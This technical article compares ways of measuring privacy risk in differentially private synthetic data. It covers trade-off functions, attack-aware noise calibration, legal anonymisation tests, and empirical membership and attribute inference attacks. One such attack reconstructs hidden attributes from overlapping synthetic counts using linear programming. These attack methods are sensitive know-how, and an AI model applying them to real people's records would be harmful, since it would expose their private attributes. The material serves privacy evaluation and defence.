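|---|---|
| Standard conversion from epsilon and delta | more than 99 points |
| Rényi DP, which limits an average of the probability ratio raised to a power | 73 points |
| Trade-off function | 52 points |

The formula 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 reproduces the last figure. The worst case is an attacker who starts at 24% and can reach at most 76%.

The paper also states that an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000 gains less than 0.001 percentage points. That result depends on the formula and the baseline. Always guessing "no" is right 99.99% of the time, and from that baseline the general bound allows a gain of 0.01 points, enough to reach 100%. If the analyst instead uses the disease's prevalence, 0.01%, as the baseline, the cap is 1.06% and the gain is 1.05 points. Only the separate bound for yes/no secrets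 gives a gain below 0.001 points, even if μ doubles to allow for add-remove neighbours.

The claim is correct, but it concerns overall accuracy, which can hardly change when a disease is this rare. It is less reassuring for someone who has the disease. At a replace-one μ of 1.41, an attacker's test that wrongly flags one healthy person in 10,000 can correctly flag about 1% of the people who are ill. Being flagged by this test raises the chance that a person has the disease from 0.01% to about 1%.

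The state-level figure also covers only part of the census. A later paper by the same team, *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026), reanalyzes the data with the replace-one definition that the Bureau uses and with noise that varies between questions. In one of the paper's budget allocations, one of the ten sets of state questions gets four times the budget of each of the others. This raises the state-level μ to about 1.61 and the largest advantage from 52 points to 58.

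The whole file covers eight geographic levels, from the nation down to the city block, and has an epsilon of 26.34 at the same delta. This total budget corresponds to a μ of about 3.15, which caps the attacker's advantage at about 88 points. With a budget this large, the recalculated cap is not much more reassuring than the standard one. An attacker who wants a single attribute faces a stricter limit because, as *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) notes, the budgets for individual attributes are much smaller than the total.

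### Less noise for the same risk

If the usual conversion overstates risk, organisations that rely on it add more noise than they need. Su and colleagues (2024) calculated that the Census Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25%, depending on the geographic level, while keeping nearly the same guarantee.

Kulynych and colleagues found that their bound allowed about 20% less noise than the Rényi DP method at the same maximum risk. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify texts as positive or negative, using a training method that adds noise to every update. They required that no attacker's chance of reconstructing a training record rise by more than 15 percentage points. The model's accuracy was 52%, little better than chance, with the noise required by the Rényi method, and 70% with the noise required by their own bound. The gain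 was smaller for an image classifier with a 25-point limit, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 68%.

They also simulated a database that answers statistical questions with noise. When the attacker's baseline was 10% and the advantage was limited to 20 points, their analysis allowed 15 questions, while the default calculation in a standard software package allowed five.

These gains suggest choosing the noise directly from a limit on attack success, which Kulynych and colleagues call attack-aware calibration. Usually, the organisation first converts that limit into an epsilon at some small delta, then finds the noise that satisfies that epsilon and delta.

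Suppose the hospital wants to publish its table of age by diagnosis and will accept an advantage of at most 10 points under replace-one. Setting 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 = 0.1 gives a μ of 0.25. Changing one patient's row changes two counts by 1 each, so the noise needs a sigma of about 5.6. The usual route converts the 10-point limit to an epsilon of 0.2, which requires a sigma of about 23 at a delta of one in 100,000. With about 12 diagnosed patients at each age, a sigma of 23 would hide the pattern almost completely, while a sigma of 5.6 would leave some of it visible.

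The smaller sigma protects patients less in unusual releases. With a sigma of 5.6, epsilon is about 0.9 at that delta, so some releases could multiply an attacker's odds by up to 2.5, whereas the factor would almost never exceed 1.2 with a sigma of 23. A limit on advantage limits only the average over all releases, so a hospital that worries about a patient in an unusual release may still want the smaller epsilon.

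### AIM-GDP

Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, were the first to choose the noise for synthetic data in this way. They needed a generator whose guarantee they could state as a trade-off function, so they modified AIM, which alternates between selection and measurement steps.

AIM keeps track of its budget in zero-concentrated DP, a relative of Rényi DP. This unit suits the selection steps but describes bell-curve noise imprecisely when someone converts it into a trade-off function. The new version, AIM-GDP, runs the same procedure and keeps its accounts in μ². A measurement with noise of width sigma costs 1/sigma². For the selection steps, Ganev and colleagues had to derive a new formula. The random draw that picks a marginal has a parameter ν (nu), which controls how strongly the odds favour marginals with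 high scores, and a draw costs

(2Φ⁻¹(1/(exp(ν/2) + 1)))²

AIM-GDP adds up these amounts as it goes and stops when they reach the total μ² the user set. Simple addition remains valid even though AIM decides during the run how many rounds to run and how much noise to add in each.

In this unit, a selection uses roughly one and a half times as much privacy budget, relative to a measurement, as it does in AIM's original accounting. The change still helps because AIM uses about 90% of its budget for measurement. Ganev and colleagues say that it would not help programs that use most of their budget for selection, and that a version of AIM with Gaussian noise in both steps could have even tighter accounting.

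They compared the two versions on four standard datasets, with epsilons from 0.5 to 5. At the same epsilon and delta, AIM-GDP's marginals were on average 3% closer to the real ones. The gain was much larger when they fixed the attacker's advantage in membership inference and let each method choose its own noise. On Adult, which records attributes such as country of origin for about 32,000 people, choosing the noise directly from the attack limit improved utility by 51% over going through epsilon. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from leaving epsilon out of the calculation rather than from the new accounting for the selection steps.

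The limit Ganev and colleagues set on membership inference also applies to attribute inference. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the largest advantage in a membership test caps the advantage in guessing an attribute, at any baseline. If a hospital limits membership advantage to 10 points, no strong adversary can gain more than 10 points in guessing a diagnosis.

### The recalculated figure is still a cap

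A trade-off function describes the pair of neighbouring datasets that is easiest to tell apart and an attacker who knows every record but one, so a lower cap is not a prediction of what an attacker will achieve. Kulynych and colleagues present their results as limits on risk, and they expect that analysts could tighten them further for attackers who know less.

The gap between the recalculated cap and the success of actual attacks may still be large. According to the SYNTHIA interview, an epsilon as high as 100 often limits attacks well in practical tests. With Gaussian noise and a delta of one in 100,000, an epsilon of 100 corresponds to a μ of more than 10. The recalculated cap for a 50/50 secret is then practically 100%, so it cannot explain why those attacks fail.

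## The case for relying on measured attacks

If attacks fail at an epsilon of 100, where every version of the cap is close to 100%, an organisation could set the cap aside, attack its own release and report the result. Statistical agencies worked this way long before DP. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) describes how agencies altered the data, measured the disclosure risk and the loss of accuracy, and changed the settings until both were acceptable. Supporters of DP hoped its guarantee would make these measurements unnecessary, since it holds before anyone looks at the output. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that the guarantee can replace measurement only at small epsilons, which add too much noise to record-level data. At large epsilons, they argue, it "becomes meaningless" and someone still has to measure the risk.

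The two authors favour a rival method, a reworked k-anonymity, so they are not neutral. However, the caps near 100% at large epsilons support them on this point.

### Realistic attackers

Like the strong adversary, the weaker attackers in many experiments have unrealistic powers. Hafner and Sun (2024) point out in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* that researchers usually let the attacker draw any number of tables from the generator and train copies of it. A hospital that publishes one file may allow neither. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) say in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* that practical situations typically do not meet the conditions for such attacks.

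The right attack to test depends on how the data is released. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) observe in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that vendors increasingly sell access to the generator, so a customer can draw unlimited tables. Hafner and Sun would therefore fit the attack to each case. They expect data owners to find such tests easier to understand than a guarantee, and they think organisations could add less noise if they stopped defending against attackers who do not exist.

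Membership experiments also tend to make the attacker's task easier, since half of the candidates are usually in the real data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, assume that 10% are. Suppose an attack flags 1% of the people who are in the data and 0.1% of those who are not. If half of the candidates are in the data, 91% of the flagged people are really in it, compared with 53% if only 10% of the candidates are. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed well-known attacks on classifiers and concluded that they pose only a weak threat under realistic conditions.

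### Why a large epsilon can still stop an attack

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical explanation in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. DP's guarantee holds even when the attacker knows every record but one and the dataset is the one that exposes the target most, but a practical attacker has neither advantage.

They model this attacker with a definition called practical membership privacy. It starts from a parent set of 2n people, such as the customers of a health insurer. The real table D holds a random half of them. The attacker has the full records of all 2n people but does not know which half is in D. A program M satisfies the definition at ε̃ if, for every person x in the parent set and every set S of outputs,

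exp(−ε̃) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ exp(ε̃) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D]

The probabilities average over the random choice of D as well as the program's own noise. Lowy and colleagues prove that this attacker guesses membership correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + exp(−ε̃)). This is the ordinary cap with ε̃ in place of ε, and ε̃ is never larger than ε.

An exact count shows how much the averaging can matter. Suppose 2,000 people in a parent set of 20,000 have the diagnosis, and the hospital publishes the exact number among its 10,000 patients. The strong adversary can learn the target's diagnosis by subtraction. But the count varies by about 21 from one random half of the parent set to another, which hides a single person's contribution from the practical attacker. If this attacker uses the count to guess whether one of the 2,000 is a patient, the guess is right about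 51% of the time.

Lowy and colleagues calculated ε̃ for the two operations MST and AIM rely on, random selection and Gaussian noise. For some parent sets, random selection with an epsilon of 7.5 has an ε̃ of 0.1, which lowers the cap from 99.9% to 52.5%. The size of the reduction varies greatly across their simulations.

| Operation and data | DP epsilon | ε̃ | Practical attacker's highest success |
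|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, 6 records out of 12 | 28.5 | 2.14 | 89% |
| Random selection, 6 out of 12, with two extreme outliers | 10 | 0.12 | 53% |
| Bell-curve noise on an average, 100 records out of 200 | over 10 | under 0.9 | 71% |

In the first simulation, most of the reduction comes from the data being far from the worst case. In the simulation with outliers, almost all of it comes from the attacker's uncertainty about who else is in the table.

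The result is limited. Six records are far fewer than any real release would contain, although Lowy and colleagues expect the protection to improve as the number grows. They did not analyse a complete generator, and ε̃ does not add up across steps or releases as epsilon does, because each output can reduce the attacker's uncertainty. They "do not advocate" their definition as a substitute for DP. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) warns that side information nobody has today may become widely available later, which would make a release that relied on its absence unsafe.

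### From membership to attributes

Under DP, a limit on membership inference also applies to inferring a yes/no attribute, with epsilon at most doubled. Lowy and colleagues do not prove this for their own definition, but the same argument works there when delta is zero.

If two parent sets differ only in whether the 52-year-old woman has the diagnosis, removing her leaves the same people in both, so a random table without her is the same reference point for each. If ε̃ is 0.1 for both parent sets, the output probabilities with either version of her row are within a factor of exp(0.1) of that reference, and so within a factor of exp(0.2) of each other. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing her diagnosis correctly can then raise it to at most 55%.

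Like the recalculated cap, this limits only what an attacker can learn from the woman's own row. A real attacker may gain much more than 5 points by learning population patterns from the release.

### The legal tests and their attacks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Whether data are anonymous depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including their cost and the time they take. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, released new guidance for consultation. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identification need not be zero but must be "insignificant in reality". Supporters of measured attacks can fairly argue that this standard is closer to what attacks measure than to what a worst-case bound guarantees.

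A 2014 opinion named three risks, which the new guidance refines: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about them. An inference counts against a release only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights and interests, and depends on the release rather than general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to produce the release again without that person's record and see whether the inference still works. Add-remove DP is based on the same comparison between neighbouring datasets.

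Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk with an attack.

| Legal risk | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing | Looks for unusually specific outputs that recur, then compares the generator's behaviour with and without the suspected record |
| Linkability | Membership inference | Tests whether a known record was in the real data |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Predicts a hidden attribute, and checks whether the target's presence in the data made the prediction better |
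| All three | Reconstruction | Recovers whole records |

For inference they recommend the no-box attack by Annamalai and colleagues. They list two attacks for reconstruction, none for singling out, and five for linkability, one of which works from the release and a reference dataset. They model their approach on the "motivated intruder" test of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in which a competent person with suitable resources tries to identify people. They set no pass mark, since the acceptable level of attack success depends on context, and they want organisations to repeat the tests as attacks improve.

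An organisation may not need all of these attacks. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that the singling-out and linkability attacks are largely redundant, because isolating a record does harm mainly by revealing further attributes. If so, the hospital should focus its testing on inferring diagnoses.

Ganev and De Cristofaro reject similarity scores as a substitute for attacks. Many vendors check only that synthetic rows are no closer to the real training rows than held-out real rows are. A file that copies every held-out row would pass, although it publishes real people's records. They also don't want attacks to replace DP, and they conclude that DP, properly applied, can reduce all three risks enough for synthetic data to count as anonymous.

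*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) tested the method at scale on Google search records, which were not synthetic. The researchers picked 98,501 real people, such as conference speakers and athletes, and built profiles of them from public sources. They then searched the data for each person, and Google checked the suspected matches. They identified 0.094% of the people, and each confirmed match took three hours and cost €105 on average. This rate was below their 0.47% threshold, so they judged the risk of identification insignificant.

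That percentage is still about 90 people. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, and says an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person. The threshold also reflected legal and technical controls on the companies that would receive the data, and a public synthetic file has no such controls.

### What a failed attack shows

*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that a membership attack on AIM-generated health data did little better than chance on eight chosen people at an epsilon of 10. It concludes that an epsilon of 5 is "fairly conservative" for these data. The attack measured how close each target was to the nearest synthetic row. Hafner and Sun describe this as the simplest approach and cite a stronger one that compares summary statistics. The paper's conclusion is too broad because the failure of a weak attack is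 little evidence of what a better one would find.

Hafner and Sun respond by using the strongest attack available to each realistic attacker. Regulators also expect organisations to reassess the risk as techniques improve. Reassessment works reasonably well for data that stay under the organisation's control. But a hospital cannot recall a file that strangers have downloaded, so it can only learn from a later test that the patients are now exposed.

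Average results can also hide the people most at risk. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) cites evidence that membership attacks succeed more often on rare records, even when overall scores look good. Suppose the hospital attacks 300 randomly chosen patients and exposes none. It can be 95% confident that the same attack would expose fewer than about 1% of all patients, but that could still mean 100 people.

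The hospital could instead test every patient, training perhaps 500 copies of the generator for each one. The five million runs would take more than nine years on one machine at a minute per run. Testing only patients who look unusual takes less computation but can miss someone at risk. As Hafner and Sun explain, the risk depends on how much the generator changes when a record is added, and a record that is hard to fit may change it very little.

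A result for one dataset may not hold for another, and d'Entremont and colleagues caution that theirs may not hold even for other groups in the same countries. Because results depend on context, Hafner and Sun favor testing each release and doubt that a universal benchmark is practical. But a hospital that publishes a file every year cannot combine five tests that found low risk into a statement about the risk of all five files together, as it could with five epsilons.

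Zhao and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from such objections. They argue that authors who claim privacy must support the claim, and that using synthetic data does not support it. Such authors should state which attacker and inference the claim concerns, which risks it leaves out, and what evidence backs it. The evidence can be a DP guarantee with its epsilon, an attack, or risk figures broken down by group. A failed attack is only provisional evidence of privacy.

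For example, the hospital could claim that an attacker with only the file and a patient's age, sex and postcode guessed diagnoses no better for its patients than for similar people outside the table. Others could then try to refute this claim. But a guarantee with an epsilon of 10 would also meet the standard, so the standard gives no reason to prefer either attacks or guarantees.

### Where the three views part

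Supporters of all three views can accept the same theorems but disagree about what counts as leakage. Under DP, a correct guess based on population patterns is not leakage, but it is under a test that compares the guess with what the attacker knew before the release.

The recalculated cap on attack success usually rises more slowly with epsilon than the standard cap. Measured success need not follow either cap, because it depends on which associations the generator keeps.

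The gap between the bound and the measured attacks has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite advice. If the bound describes an attacker and a dataset that do not occur in practice, the hospital can accept a larger epsilon. If researchers have not yet found the best attack, a larger epsilon would leave patients exposed to whoever finds it. Recalculating the bound removes only the part of the gap that comes from a crude conversion.

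A differential privacy (DP) guarantee covers a defined unit, often one row, and only the steps that the DP analysis includes. If a patient has several rows or the code has an error, the stated epsilon can be wrong for the actual release. An attack on the finished file tests what the hospital did, including its mistakes, but it finds only the mistakes it can exploit.

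## Does a correct guess from population patterns count as leakage?

The hospital's synthetic table might show that the diagnosis is rare among people under 40 and common among people over 80. Anyone who downloads it can then guess that a particular 85-year-old woman probably has the diagnosis. The guess is about equally good whether she is one of the 10,000 patients or has never been to the hospital. DP limits only what her own row adds, so it does not limit this guess unless epsilon is so small that the noise hides the age pattern. Epsilon therefore caps leakage only if such guesses don't count as leakage; otherwise, it can't be used to predict how much a release leaks.

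### The argument that statistical inference is science

The designers of DP chose not to count inferences from population patterns as leakage. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* traces this principle to the original DP literature, which used the height of the radio host Terry Gross as an example. An attacker who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from a table of average heights by nationality, even though she is not in the table. A definition that forbade this would forbid publishing averages. Kifer and colleagues make the same objection to comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, since by that standard even the finding that smoking causes cancer violates privacy.

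The argument became public in 2021, when the US Census Bureau released demonstration data from the DP system it planned to use for the 2020 census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues used these data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They combined how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic makeup of the voter's census block. Their predictions were about as accurate as those from the 2010 census data, and they concluded that the DP system might not protect privacy universally.

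Ten specialists in DP and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They give the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. We can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, but researchers established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. The specialists write that "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They add that when a woman moves house, the ethnicity predicted from her surname and address can change although she has not, so the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity. On this view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the DP data were still useful.

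A standard test of usefulness trains a classifier on synthetic rows and checks its predictions on real people. The standard attribute inference attack does almost the same thing, so high raw accuracy can be read as a sign of useful data or of leakage. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, run both tests and use the attacker's accuracy as a proxy for leakage. When they replaced synthetic rows that lay too close to real ones, the attacks succeeded about as often as before. We can't tell from raw accuracy whether the filter failed to protect anyone or the attacks had relied on population patterns all along.

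The same principle also weakens an attack that the Census Bureau had used to argue that its old system was unsafe. The attack inferred people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block in the 2010 tables. It made a guess for 85% of people (its recall), and 75% of those guesses were right (its precision). *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reports that guessing the majority race of each block has the same precision and a recall of 98%, and calls this a "simple inference non-attack". The Bureau's researchers later excluded everyone who belonged to the majority in their block, and could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people.

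### The argument that the harm is the same

If a stranger guesses someone's diagnosis, the source of the guess makes no difference to that person. In *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, Cormode (2011) trained classifiers on data that satisfied DP and used them to infer "private" attributes accurately. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang use the term non-independent reasoning for this way of learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. They object that DP assumes such reasoning violates nobody's privacy.

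The smoking example also depends on everyone already knowing that smoking causes cancer. But the hospital's table may be the only source on how a rare disease is distributed in one town. Releasing it could let an employer or insurer make guesses about residents that were impossible before. Residents who refused to give the hospital their data would be just as exposed, with no say in the release.

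DP gives some protection against patterns in small groups. If changing one row can multiply the probability of an output by at most exp(ε), changing k rows can multiply it by at most exp(kε). At a replace-one epsilon of 0.1, a pattern that depends on a family of five can therefore shift an attacker's odds by a factor of at most 1.65. For a pattern that depends on 1,000 people, the bound is exp(100), which is too large to be a useful limit. At an epsilon of 1, even the family of five gets little protection, because the bound is 148.

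Critics are right that a DP release can harm people, but adding noise to protect individual rows is the wrong remedy, as defenders argue. Someone has to decide whether to publish the pattern at all, and epsilon doesn't help with that decision unless the group is small.

### Attacks that only filled in missing values

By 2022 several papers had reported that an attacker with access to a trained model could infer hidden attributes of the people in its training data. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) suspected that these attacks were just imputation, a routine way to fill in missing survey answers from what is known about similar people.

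The researchers built two datasets, one with 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and the other with about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US census survey. They drew 50,000 records from each and trained a small neural network on them. The hospital network predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the census network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. The attacker knew everything in a training record except one sensitive attribute, tried each possible value, and used the model's outputs to choose between them. The imputation baseline was a neural network trained on other records from the same source, without access to the model under attack.

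Always guessing the most common ethnicity was right for 72% of patients, and imputation did no better. Three attacks scored between 58% and 64%. A fourth reached 74%, but it combined the model's confidence with the imputation's estimate.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attacker does on people with an uncommon value, so Jayaraman and Evans also gave the attacker a harder task. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in the training data, 28% of whom were Hispanic. The table shows the share of these picks that were correct.

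| Records the attacker already had | Imputation alone | With the model's outputs | With the model's internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records of similar patients gained almost nothing from the model, while one with 50 records gained a lot because the model had learned population patterns that the attacker had not.

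Further tests suggest that the gain came from patterns in the population rather than from individual rows. Jayaraman and Evans identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom the model exposed and imputation missed. When they deleted these patients from the training data and retrained the model, it still exposed about 23 of them.

They also trained the hospital model with DP at an epsilon of 1. When the attacker had 5,000 records, the attack on the model's internal workings was right 49% of the time on patients in the training data and 48% on patients outside it. When the attacker had 50 records, the same attack was right 46% of the time, against 24% for imputation. DP had no visible effect on this 22-point gain over imputation.

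Jayaraman and Evans partly agree with both sides. They see no added risk when the attacker could make the same inference from public data, but a "legitimate privacy alarm" when the data are not public. They insist that experiments separate inferences that depend on a person's own record from inferences based on population patterns, because the remedies differ. A person can avoid the first kind by staying out of the data, but only the organisation can prevent the second, by releasing less. Their experiments concerned classifiers, but the distinction probably matters even more for synthetic data, which organisations publish to share population patterns.

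### Randomising the target's secret

Annamalai and colleagues separate leakage from correct guesses based on population patterns by replacing the target's secret with the result of a coin flip, so those patterns don't help the attacker guess it.

They run 500 rounds of this game for each setting. In each round they draw 1,000 real records, pick a target, flip the coin, leave all other secrets unchanged, and run the generator. The attacker receives the synthetic table and everyone's quasi-identifiers, and guesses how the coin landed.

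If an attack reliably beats the 50% baseline, the extra accuracy must come from the target's own row. The two tables the coin could produce are neighbours under replace-one, so the accuracy cap for a 50% baseline applies directly, which is 73.1% at an epsilon of 1. The attack that Annamalai and colleagues designed for the game beat 50% by a wide margin against several generators without DP, so attribute inference on synthetic data is not always just imputation.

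The design doesn't measure what an attacker can infer from population patterns. If the hospital's table let a stranger infer nearly every real diagnosis from age alone, the attacker in this game could still score 50%. The design also leaves out people who share their quasi-identifiers with someone else, and it is easy to apply only to secrets with two values. For an attribute with 20 values, Annamalai and colleagues would run the attack 20 times, and the errors would accumulate.

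The coin can also create an unusual record, such as a 25-year-old woman with a disease of old age. Her row may then influence the generator more than her true row would, so the game may overstate the risk to ordinary patients. With 500 rounds, the margin of error near 50% is about 4 points either way, so the game cannot detect small leaks. The game also requires running the generator repeatedly, so it cannot test a single file that the hospital has already published.

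### Comparing people inside and outside the data

The hospital can leave the secrets unchanged and compare two groups of real people. Before fitting the generator, it sets aside a random control group of patients. It fits the generator to the rest and publishes or tests the synthetic table. An attacker then uses the table to guess the diagnoses of some patients from each group. The difference between the attacker's success rates on the two groups is the train/held-out gap.

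Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, built this comparison into a tool called Anonymeter. They use the control group to estimate how much of the attacker's success comes from the general usefulness of the data. They also compare the attack with random guessing. If the attack does no better than chance, it is too weak for a small gap between its success on the training records and on the control group to be good evidence of privacy.

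In 2014, before it was common to use people outside the training data as a baseline, Fredrikson and colleagues tried to infer sensitive attributes of patients by attacking a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their attack did 22 points better than a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each value. They also ran the attack on patients outside the training data but didn't treat the result as a baseline. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, the attack did only 3 points better on patients in the training data than on those outside it, so they drew the wrong conclusion about the model's risk.

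The method takes little compute, because the hospital fits the generator once and can then attack thousands of people. Epsilon also caps the gap that the method measures, because swapping a patient in the data for one in the control group gives a neighbouring dataset.

The comparison assumes that people in the control group are unrelated to people in the data. If a mother's row is in the data and her son is in the control group, her hereditary illness may help the attacker guess his. That would raise the measured baseline, so the gap between the groups would understate the leak. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* estimates that the effect is small when about 1% of people have this kind of link to someone in the data, but it could be large in banking data with many joint accounts.

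The comparison also requires people outside the data. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, points out that a dataset covering a whole population leaves nobody to compare with. The UK's synthetic census comes close to this. The organisation then has to decide which inferences are acceptable. Snoke suggests that the decision could depend on the size of the group, the harm a disclosure could do, or how much the attribute varies within the group, but doesn't recommend any of these criteria. The coin-flip game still works on a census because it doesn't need anyone outside the data.

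An average gap can also hide a few people who are badly exposed. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, showed this for membership inference on a bank's marketing data. Tapre released every training record from a class that made up 3% of the data, along with harmless records for everyone else. The attack identified all 741 exposed people, but the leak over the whole table was only about 3%, so the release passed a test that tolerated 5%. Scoring each group separately reveals the problem, but small groups often have too few people for a reliable score.

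### Comparing with an attacker who learned elsewhere

Another approach replaces the control group with a second attacker. *Neighborhood Watch* uses two classifiers, one trained on the synthetic table and one on separate real records. Both copy the value found in the most similar records, and the test counts the hidden attributes for which the classifier trained on synthetic data is more accurate.

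*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* uses a stronger rival, which learns from the original data with only the target removed and may use any prediction method. In one example, an attacker predicts the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. The attacker has gained nothing over a rival who has noticed that nearly all construction workers are men, although the result would look like a severe breach if compared with a coin toss. This rival is deliberately unrealistic and represents the best guess that anyone could make without the target's own record.

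The comparison measures different things depending on the rival. If the rival has plenty of records from the same population, better guesses from the synthetic data suggest that it contains information about the individuals. If the rival has only what a real attacker could find, the improvement also reflects population knowledge that the release has made available. Critics of the DP definition are interested in that second quantity, which neither the coin-flip game nor a control group measures.

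The choice of rival is also the method's main weakness. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiment, an attacker who could see the model's internal workings had an advantage of 2 points over a rival with 5,000 records and 26 points over a rival with 50. An organisation could make almost any release look safe or dangerous by changing how much the rival knows.

Synthetic data also usually reflect general patterns less accurately than real data. An attacker who uses them may therefore guess less accurately overall than the rival who uses real data, yet still expose a few people whose rows the generator copied. Related records also distort this comparison, especially if the rival's method memorises individual rows.

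### An attack that is right 80% of the time on members and 79% on others

Suppose half of the hospital's patients have smoked, and an attacker guesses each person's smoking history from age, sex and postcode. Without the release, the attacker is right 50% of the time. With it, the attacker is right for 80% of the patients in the data and 79% of the people in the control group.

Bun and colleagues' argument implies that the leak is 1 percentage point, because the attacker was right about 80% of patients in the data and would still have had a 79% chance of being right about a patient who had kept her record out. Under DP with a delta of zero, being in the data can cut the attacker's error rate by a factor of at most exp(ε). The error rate is 21% for patients outside the data, so at a replace-one epsilon of 1 it could fall to 7.7% for patients in the data, and the attacker could be right 92.3%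 of the time. The measured 80% is far below that limit. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit would be 81%.

Someone who judges the release by its harm would say it raised the attacker's success by 30 points for patients and 29 points for everyone else. To prevent most of that increase, the hospital would have had to weaken the link between smoking and the other columns, which researchers may need. A slightly smaller epsilon would not have been enough.

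Comparison with the rival attacker can support either conclusion, depending on how accurate public sources are. If a public health survey lets anyone guess smoking history with 79% accuracy, the release adds 1 percentage point for patients and nothing for other people. If the best public source allows only 65%, the release adds 15 points for patients and 14 for others.

Even the 1-point difference may be due to chance. If the hospital tests 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points either way. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12,500 people in each group, more than the hospital has. Tapre gives a formula for how many people a test needs to reliably pass a leak-free release. Like Giomi and colleagues, Tapre measures the gap relative to the room left for improvement, so with a baseline of 79%, the gap here is 1/21, or 4.8%. With a tolerance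 of 5%, the formula requires about 32,600 people in each group.

If the gap is real, how it is spread across patients matters. The attacker might do slightly better on everyone, or might know the answer for certain for 4.8% of the patients, about 476 people, and be right 79% of the time on the rest. Both cases average 80%.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* therefore lets an attacker decline to guess, and its score combines precision with recall. It treats any score below 0.5 as safe. In this example, an attacker who guesses about everyone scores about 0.05. If the attacker can recognise those 476 patients and guesses only about them, the score rises to about 0.8, assuming the baseline stays at 79%.

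## How attack success changes with epsilon

An experiment that varies epsilon can measure how much an attacker learns from the target's own row, or how often the attacker is right for any reason, including population patterns. Annamalai and colleagues measured the first with their coin-flip game. Golob and colleagues measured the second for six DP generators and used the gap between training and held-out records to check the first. The two measures rise at different values of epsilon, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

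### Working out a secret from overlapping counts

The attack that Annamalai and colleagues designed takes counts from the synthetic table. Suppose the 52-year-old target is one of only two women of that age in the hospital's table, and the other 52-year-old is one of only two women from a small village. If half of the synthetic women aged 52 have the diagnosis, one of the two real women probably has it. If no synthetic woman from the village has it, the other 52-year-old probably doesn't either, so the target probably does. The attacker knows who belongs to each group because the game supplies everyone's quasi-identifiers.

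The full attack solves thousands of these puzzles together. It gives every real person i an unknown number tᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "has the secret attribute". It then takes many groups defined by two known attributes, such as women aged 52, and estimates for each one

share of real people in the group with the secret ≈ (share of the group's synthetic rows with the secret) × (group's share of the real table)

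The attacker knows the second factor exactly, and using it improved accuracy by up to 11 points over estimating the whole quantity from the synthetic rows. The estimates are noisy, so no set of values fits them all. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the values of tᵢ that minimise the total absolute error, then rounds the target's value to 0 or 1. A single attack took less than five minutes in almost all settings.

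The attack needs a release that preserves many counts, because a table of 1,000 people has 1,000 unknowns. It failed with two-column tables, which supplied only about 100 equations on average, and succeeded with three-column tables, which supplied about 5,000.

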